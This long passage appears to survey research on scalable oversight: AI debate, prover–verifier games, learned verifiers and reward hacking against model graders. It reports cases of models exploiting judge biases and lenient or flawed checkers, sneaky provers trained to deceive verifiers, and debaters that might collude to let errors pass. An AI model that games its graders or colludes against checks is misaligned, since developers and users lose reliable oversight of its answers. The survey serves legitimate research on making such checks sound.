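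A persuasive style can also sway a judge towards either side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No trick had a significant effect by itself.

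This setup probably made the tricks look stronger than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out the trick, which debate is supposed to allow.

### Training models with debate

Debate was designed as a training method, but most experiments have used models not trained to debate. An exception is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, writing solutions to mathematics problems as Alice and criticising them as Bob. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model kept fixed during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in her favour,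 and Bob received the rest.

Without Bob, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on tasks without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training.

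This result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped him from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They note that a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues also improved accuracy, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

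### What debate assumes

The theorems assume that one debater follows the honest strategy, so they don't cover two debaters that cooperate against the judge. Opposite rewards discourage such cooperation during training, because a debater that overlooks its opponent's error gives up a win. But under the plan in doubly-efficient debate, no person takes part after training, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Alice and Bob were copies of a model that had learned to let each other's errors pass, the check would fail. The delivery company could insert known errors and count how many Bob reports, but this would measure a false-accept rate for those errors, not the soundness error.

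The debaters also need similar abilities. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory treats them as the same model or similar models, with access to the same heuristics. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't answer. Kenton and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

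Equal ability between debaters does not guarantee that the true side will be more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they defended views they had been recorded as holding beforehand. This tendency helps the judge only when the models' beliefs are true.

Finally, the judge has to answer the last, small question correctly. If the judge has a consistent bias, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit it. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, gave the example of people who always rate positive-sounding claims as probable. If Bob predicts the truth, he loses to the biased judge, and if he predicts the bias, Alice can catch him in a contradiction. Irving called this a big issue and hoped that future protocols could withstand some kinds of systematic error. *An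 alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input among the assumptions a debate-based safety argument would need.

For the advice about leasing vans, debate removes the need to write out the whole procedure beforehand, because Alice can break the question down as the argument proceeds. But under the protocol of Li and colleagues, everyone must still agree in advance on how the answers to subclaims combine into a conclusion. If the advice depends entirely on whether the lease includes insurance, ρ is only 1, and Bob picks that question for the next round. If the advice is right only when 20 separate conditions all hold, ρ is 20, and a protocol with a limit of 4 will reject the argument even if Alice is right about every condition.

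## Prover–verifier games: training the verifier

The verifier in a prover–verifier game is a model that has to learn during training what counts as evidence and how to check it, whereas in a debate people write the rules and choose the judge. Training the verifier is useful for tasks where nobody can write a checker, such as deciding whether a program does what an English description asks for. However, nobody has proved that the resulting verifier is sound.

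*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prover–verifier games and identified which versions lead to a sound and complete protocol.

### The players and their losses

The two players are neural networks. The prover sees a yes-or-no question x and sends one message z. The verifier sees x and z and outputs p(1 | x, z), its probability that the answer is yes. Write y for the correct answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training adjusts each network to reduce its own loss, averaged over many questions:

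- The verifier's loss is −log p(y | x, z).
- The prover's loss is −log p(1 | x, z).

The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and tries to mislead it when the correct answer is no. The verifier must also be too weak to answer alone, for example because it receives only part of the input. Otherwise, training gives it no incentive to use the prover's message.

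The outcome depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. A player's strategy is its complete set of network weights, which determines what it does on every question. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change. If both choose at once, neither can reduce its loss by changing alone. If one chooses first, it picks the strategy that gives it the lowest loss after the other player's best response.

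### A game with two messages

A simplified version of an example from Anil and colleagues shows why the order matters. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the verifier can't tell which. For a true claim, the prover can send either a valid witness or a blank page. For a false claim, it can send only a blank page.

**When the verifier chooses first**, it commits to a 99% probability of "yes" for a witness and 1% for a blank page. On a true claim, the prover's loss (in base-2 logarithms) is about 0.01 if it sends the witness and 6.6 if it sends the blank page. So it sends the witness whenever it has one, and the verifier is nearly always right. The verifier can do better by moving its two probabilities closer to 100% and 0%.

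**The prover chooses first.** It commits to sending the witness for a fraction a of true claims. The verifier's best response is to answer "yes" to every witness and to give a blank page the probability (1 − a)/(2 − a), which is the share of blank pages that come from true claims. The prover's average loss is then

(2 − a)/2 · log₂((2 − a)/(1 − a)).

This is 1 when a = 0 and 1.19 when a = 1/2, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1. Every witness the prover sends makes a blank page look more suspicious, so the prover does best by sending only blank pages. The verifier then learns nothing and answers 50% every time.

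When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, the good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover always sends a blank message and the verifier always answers 50%. The prover has no reason to send a witness because it would not change the verifier's answer, and the verifier never receives a witness it could learn from.

A further problem arises if the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the question. It can then pick the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, and ignore the prover. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders, which fall into four groups:

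| Order of choice | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, then prover | Yes | Yes |
| Both at once | Yes | No |
| Prover, then verifier | No | No |
| Any order in which the verifier sees the question first | No | No |

These results assume that a perfect protocol exists and that the two networks can carry it out.

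Anil and colleagues trained both players at once, because finding the prover's best response to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. One task used 10 × 10 pixel images, each with a single red or blue plus sign. The prover was trained to convince the verifier that the plus was blue, and the verifier could examine only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus or, when there was none, the location of the most convincing patch it could find.

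The team then froze the verifier and attacked it. When they trained the prover further, the verifier still accepted no false claims. When they used an optimiser to search for deceptive messages directly, the verifier accepted about 1% of false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim under both attacks. The results for the image task come from the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier performed best.

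### Longer conversations and worst-case loss

With only one message, even ideal players can't go beyond NP. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, put Anil and colleagues' game, debate and several new protocols into a common framework. Each protocol specifies the players, the channels they share, who may speak when, and what each player's loss is. The main new protocols are:

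- **Single prover.** The verifier can ask questions over several rounds. With ideal players, this reaches PSPACE.
- **Two provers.** As in the multi-prover proofs described earlier, the verifier questions them separately. With ideal players, this reaches NEXP.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier should learn whether the claim is true and nothing else. Training adds a second verifier that tries to extract more, and a simulator that tries to imitate the conversation from the question and its answer alone. The prover's loss increases with the difference between the real and imitated conversations. A provider could use this to stop customers from copying a model by questioning it.

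Hammond and Adam-Day also replaced the average loss. Suppose 99% of claims are true. A verifier that accepts everything is wrong only 1% of the time, while one that catches every false claim but rejects 5% of the true ones is wrong about 5% of the time. Training on average error would favour the first verifier, even though its soundness error is 1.

Their version uses worst-case error rates instead. Let C, the completeness error, be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim, and let S, the soundness error, be its highest error rate on any false claim. The verifier tries to minimise C + S, and the prover tries to minimise C − S. If the verifier chooses first, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs, meaning those with C + S < 1. This condition is weak, since a verifier that accepts everything has C + S = 1, but once it is met, repetition can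 make both errors small.

Training can't measure C and S directly because it uses only a sample of questions. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that minimising the average loss on a large sample also gives a nearly optimal worst case if the task is regular enough. Another option is to add an adversary that searches for the true and false claims on which the verifier does worst.

### Two experiments with trained verifiers

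The experiments did not use the adversary or a method designed for games in which the verifier chooses first. In the first experiment, the players had to decide whether two small graphs of 7 to 11 nodes were isomorphic. They trained on 10,000 pairs of graphs. The verifier's neural network had only two graph-processing layers, compared with the prover's five, which limited what the verifier could work out alone.

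The verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly with a single prover and several rounds. Anil and colleagues' one-message game, debate and the two-prover protocol brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task, in which the verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for a similar point in the other. The verifier can't do this if it can't ask questions, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. In the zero-knowledge version, conversations tended to reveal less when the penalty for revealing information was higher.

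The second experiment was closer to practical use. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, played the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program solved a problem stated in English. Each of the 4,877 problems came with a correct human-written program and a copy into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. Over eight rounds, the team trained the models on the conversations that had earned them a reward.

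All the protocols did better than a verifier trained to judge programs on its own. The single-prover and two-prover protocols improved accuracy most, by around 11%. The team also ran the trained models ten times on each program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. The two-prover protocol had the fewest such programs.

Debate did worse because its verifier rejected too many correct programs. A debater arguing for rejection need only point to one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. The verifier working alone also rejected too often, and training made this worse because it learned only from its own correct guesses. When the team replaced some of its guesses with the true answers, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' accuracy changed little. So part of the original 11% gain may have come from a poorly trained baseline. Under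 every protocol, especially debate, the change also reduced the number of programs that the verifier always misjudged.

### Making solutions easier for people to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a prover–verifier game to make a model's solutions to school mathematics problems easier to follow. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. As this training went on, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The model had started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible.

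In the game, one model from the GPT-4 family played both a helpful prover and a sneaky one. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The main verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. In each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mix of solutions, including those from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

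The sneaky prover needed more training to fool each new verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors checked its solutions faster and more reliably with each round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which was much worse at mathematics. Contractors found it harder to spot errors in the sneaky prover's later solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

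Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes.

The game made the model's solutions clearer but less accurate, a loss the team called a legibility tax. The resulting model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the loss was larger than necessary because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation.

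Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separated the two. They first trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. Using Llama 2, a model from 2023, they got these results on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
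|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no space to work through the problem before writing its proof. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, about 43% of the total here, and the verifier still has to catch them.

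### Merlin–Arthur classifiers

None of these experiments gives a numerical guarantee for players that fall short of an equilibrium. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) derives one for a narrower task, in which Arthur, the verifier, classifies an input after seeing only a small part of it. One prover, Merlin, picks a part to lead Arthur to the right class, and another, Morgana, picks one to lead him to the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the part, and he may answer "don't know".

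Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and of islands. Merlin could show Arthur the sea whenever the picture contains a boat and the sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur would always be right, but the part he saw would not be evidence for his answer. Morgana can exploit this code by showing him the sky in a picture of a boat.

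The guarantee concerns precision, the probability that another input containing the same part belongs to the same class. Suppose that, in each of two equally common classes, Merlin fails to convince Arthur on at most a fraction c of inputs and Morgana fools him on at most a fraction s. Merlin's average precision is then at least

1 − c − ks / (1 − c + ks), where k = κ/α.

The number α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's at finding the parts Merlin uses. The number κ measures how unevenly parts cluster, for example when many misleading parts occur in the same few pictures of one class. If c and s are both 5%, the bound is 90% for k = 1 and about 60% for k = 10.

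The guarantee is therefore useful only if k is small, and Wäldchen and colleagues say that nobody can currently confirm that κ is small on a real dataset. For α, they argue that Morgana's search only needs to be at least as powerful as Merlin's. An auditor with a weak Morgana could measure a low s and wrongly conclude that Merlin's evidence is informative. In tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the bound.

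### What replaces the soundness theorem

A soundness theorem covers every prover. In Anil and colleagues' game, an exact equilibrium with the verifier choosing first would give the same protection against every prover the game allows, because the verifier's strategy would already account for the prover's best response. Training adjusts the networks step by step without computing that best response, and the verifier learns to reject the false proofs its training partners happened to produce. Kirchner and colleagues note that neural networks aren't formally guaranteed to find such an equilibrium efficiently. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before reaching one could behave unexpectedly.

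In the two-message game, suppose the prover can replace the blank page with any of a million meaningless strings. The trained verifier accepts one of these strings as proof of any claim and rejects the rest. A prover that tries 10,000 strings at random during training has a 1% chance of finding that string, so training will probably not reveal the flaw. The verifier's soundness error is still 1, because a prover that knows the string can get every false claim accepted.

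One way to restore a guarantee is to limit the provers it has to cover. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same model family, much as argument systems cover only provers with limited computing power. But argument systems rely on problems cryptographers believe are hard, and nobody has shown that fooling a trained verifier is hard for any family of models.

Limiting the messages can work better. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a census record with 14 entries, from which a prover may show seven. A program can try all 3,432 choices and find the worst one for that record. In the code experiment, messages could be up to 150 words long, which allows about 10^600 messages if the vocabulary is 10,000 words.

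When there are too many messages to try, developers can search for the worst prover by freezing the verifier and training new provers against it. The soundness error is at least as high as the success rate of any such attack, but a failed attack shows only that this search didn't find a prover that fools the verifier. In Kirchner and colleagues' tests, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the first round of training, but each attack ran for at most 8,000 steps. The team says there is no simple way to evaluate a verifier against every sneaky prover in the model family.

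The third option is to prove something about the trained verifier. Once training ends, the verifier is a fixed mathematical function, and a proof that it accepts only correct answers would cover every prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that traditional verification methods do not scale to the most powerful models. It also cites a 2024 project in which Gross and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees by examining a model's internals, though their approach had not yet scaled to problems like the code experiment. Such a proof would also need a formal definition of a correct answer, and the code experiment rests on the assumption that writing one is impractical.

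It may be easier to replace the trained verifier than to prove it sound. In the image experiment, the players had in effect discovered the protocol "go to this location and check for a blue plus". A programmer could write a short checker that follows this protocol and prove that its soundness error is zero. To do the same for the verifier of mathematics solutions, someone would first have to work out what rules it uses to tell good solutions from bad ones.

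## What happens when models are optimised against a learned verifier

Developers usually use a learned verifier to optimise a model's answers as well as to check them. They may have the model write many answers and keep one that passes, or train it to write answers that pass. Either method can fill the set of accepted answers with wrong ones that the verifier failed to catch.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

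Suppose the delivery company tests a trained verifier and finds that it accepts 1% of wrong answers. If a model writes 100 wrong answers to one question, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 wrong answers, it is over 99%.

Even with one answer per question, the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends, as mentioned earlier, on how often the model errs. Suppose 5% of the model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 19 of the 950 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 70% of the time. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general formula. If a fraction π of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts a fraction T of the right ones and F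 of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

For a given model, the chance that an accepted answer is right depends only on the ratio of T to F, which is 45 in the example. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) found a ratio below 2 when a model checked its own answers. At that ratio, acceptance would raise the chance that an answer is right from 5% to less than 10%. A stronger checker did well enough to choose among the model's answers.

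Repeating the check reduces errors only to the extent that the errors of each check are independent. Suppose half of the wrong answers that pass do so because of a blind spot that every copy of the verifier shares. Adding copies then lowers the false-accept rate from 2% towards 1%, but no further. Even if 90% of right answers still passed every copy, only about 83% of accepted answers would be right.

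### Sampling until an answer passes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this problem on short programming tasks. Models wrote programs until one passed a small set of tests, and that program was then checked for correctness against a much larger set. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some program passes, but it doesn't change the share of passing programs that are wrong. Some weaker models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they were allowed. In the company's example, the verifier accepts an answer after about 16 tries on average, and that answer is right 70% of the time whether the company allows 20 tries or 20,000.

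The best number of attempts was often below 10, even when computing was free, as long as there was some penalty for a wrong program. Tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and programs that pass on hard tasks are more often wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was much larger than the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts for some models was zero.

If the verifier gives scores, the company can also raise the score an answer needs to be accepted. That helps only if the very highest scores go mostly to right answers. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that small experiments can't in general show whether a verifier meets this condition. Two verifiers can give the same accuracy up to some compute budget, after which one approaches 100% and the other falls towards zero.

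Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more wrong programs among those that passed, while *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Both can be true because the first finding is about the share of passing programs that are wrong, and the second is about the share of wrong outputs that pass. Suppose a stronger model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong answers, five times the rate for the weaker model. About 93% of its accepted answers are still right, because it gives fewer wrong answers. But the company can't assume that a false-accept rate measured on one model will hold for the next.

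### Judges that share their errors

Developers often ask several models to vote, hoping that their mistakes differ. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of judges is worth more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product data for online shops.

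| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models with varied prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| The same team, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same team, six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

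Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Over all the items, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, no more often than the best single judge, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as correct, but people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings.

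Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

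Hossain and colleagues got the most independent information by mixing frontier and open-weight judges, but the mixed panel's verdicts were not always the most accurate. On one dataset, it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. On a harder safety dataset, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the frontier judges 68.0%.

Shared errors also distort how a judge rates other models. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their right answers as wrong.

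### How training finds the verifier's mistakes

Suppose that, on a hard question, a model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts and a persuasive wrong answer once in 1,000. The verifier accepts both and rejects everything else, so its false-accept rate is only 0.1%. If a developer trains the model on accepted answers, ten of every eleven training examples will be the persuasive wrong answer. The model then writes that answer most of the time, and the verifier accepts nearly every wrong answer it receives, although the verifier hasn't changed.

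Reinforcement learning has the same effect. It usually penalises the model for moving too far from its original version. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that, as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy for the reward approaches the one given by sampling until an answer passes.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is increasingly optimised against a reward model, which scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

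For the method of generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The team fitted this formula on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model only had the same effect as stopping the optimisation early.

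*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment it cites, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions reduced a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in a checker so that it accepted any wrong answer with a certain feature. The model learned to produce that feature, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the correct checker. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

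Exploiting a random error on one question doesn't help a model on the next, so training more strongly reinforces tricks that work on many questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) supports this explanation. Models exploited a verifier's errors more when the same error applied to more questions, and the effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. A model can even learn through training that a trained judge accepts empty answers.

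In most studies, nobody knows the true reward for each answer during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoided this limitation by training a small model against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer in the background. Training with one lenient verifier lowered the model's true reward in every repetition, and the drop was statistically significant in most. The model exploited a second, differently built lenient verifier even more.

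### Model graders as rewards

For open-ended questions, developers often give a model grader a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A rubric for the advice about vans might require the answer to state whether the lease includes insurance and who pays for repairs. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, which were not used in training, checked the grading. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the model's newly credited criteria all three frontier models rejected.

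| Grader and subject | Rejected share of new credits |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria. Those rates were a poor guide to what the model would learn. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. A credit counted as wrong only if all three frontier models rejected it, so the true share of wrong credits could be higher. The three models may also share blind spots.

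The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but they were the same kinds of mistakes. The most common was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. With the van rubric, for example, a grader might give full credit to an answer that mentions insurance but not repairs. Graders also gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or for mentioning the right general topic.

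Using a better grader does not fix a bad rubric. When a model was trained with the strong grader, frontier judges using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's, but frontier judges without the rubrics preferred the original's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so training did little to discourage doubtful claims.

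### Comparing proof graders with experts

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are a good test for model graders because experts can usually say whether a proof is correct. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The grader's average grades for the models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends that people check individual grades. Errors on single proofs can cancel out in an average, but they still matter when a user relies on one proof or a developer uses each grade as a reward.

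*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared the verdicts of three inexpensive judges with a human grader's on 1,000 proofs. A proof passed only if all three judges accepted it. The judges passed 45 proofs that the grader had failed and rejected 76 that the grader had passed. The grader had given 32 of those 45 proofs 4 or 5 points out of 7, scores that the judges' simplified scale didn't include. So most of the 45 disagreements were about nearly complete proofs.

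Other graders have been much too lenient. *RefGrader* (2025) found that models grading a proof in a single pass gave too many points to weak and partly correct work. *QEDBENCH* (2026) cites research in which judges accepted more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If 5% of solutions were correct, fewer than 7% of those such a judge accepted would be correct. Some graders in *QEDBENCH*'s own tests approved proofs because they read coherently, and training can easily make proofs more coherent without making them valid.

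### A second model to check the critique

A grader can also give the right score for the wrong reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward based on how close its score came to an expert's. If a proof deserved a 0, the verifier could earn the full reward for giving that score even if it invented the flaws it listed.

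To discourage this, experts graded a sample of the verifier's critiques, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of three numbers: one for using the required format, one for the accuracy of its score, and one for the meta-verifier's rating of its critique. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Some of that gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than writing better critiques.

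Because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, Shao and colleagues were able to label new proofs automatically. The verifier wrote several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier assessed every flaw they reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed flaws in enough of the critiques, and full marks if it confirmed none. These automatic labels replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

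The meta-verifier can only assess flaws that some critique has reported. On the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. A flaw the verifier cannot detect will get past all 64, and the automatic labelling could add the faulty proof to the training data as correct. The team therefore had experts grade the final proofs. The experts confirmed full solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and awarded 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

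### Auditing the verifier again

Training changes the wrong answers a model produces, so developers need to measure the verifier's error rate again on answers from the current model. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. They recommend measuring the verifier's errors at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. An auditor can show with 95% confidence that the false-accept rate is below 1% if the verifier rejects all of about 300 randomly chosen wrong answers. This result applies only to the model that wrote those answers.

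Expert labels are expensive, so a developer might want another model to do most of the audit. The usual way to correct for the judge model's errors is to have it score a large set of answers, have experts score a small random sample of the same kind, and adjust the judge's average by the average gap between expert and judge scores on that sample. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no such method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores.

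The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the judge also gives yes-or-no scores, that the experts label a random sample, and that the estimate is correct on average. It concerns a model's average accuracy, so a weak judge could still recognise an error in a particular answer, especially if a witness or an opponent points it out.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt also show that a judge needs auditing even if it has a high rate of agreement with experts. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can overstate one model's accuracy by 10 percentage points and understate another's by 10, so it could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true accuracies differed by almost 20 points.

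### Bringing in stronger checks

Developers can also retrain the verifier on the mistakes a model has found. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining reduced the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the original judges had allowed. But a fresh search found new inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

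A developer can check every answer with a weak verifier and use a more reliable strong verifier on only some of them. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy is to accept answers with a high score from the weak verifier, reject those with a low score, and send the rest to the strong one. This policy assumes that the weak verifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that the strong verifier would approve 80% of the answers that score 0.8. Optimisation can break that assumption, because a model trained on those scores learns to write wrong answers that score high enough to be accepted without the strong check.

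The more exploitable the weak check is, the more often the strong check has to intervene. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct checker at every tenth training step was enough to keep a mild flaw from halting progress. Preventing a complete collapse required a correct checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that triggered the flaw.

Fixed checkers are the best option where they exist. Gupta and Joshi report that when simple programs for comparing mathematical answers accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, although they also reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. Those rejections slow training but don't reward mistakes. In another study they cite, a model trained without an answer key. It treated its own most common answer as correct if Lean could verify it. Across nine benchmarks, it averaged 35.40%, compared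 with 35.56% for training on the true answers.

A fixed checker still has to test the right property. In one benchmark, models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether their rule gave the right labels. After training, one model listed the labels one by one, without finding any rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter checker also tested whether the rule still worked after the objects in the examples were renamed, and this kept the gap between measured and true reward close to zero.
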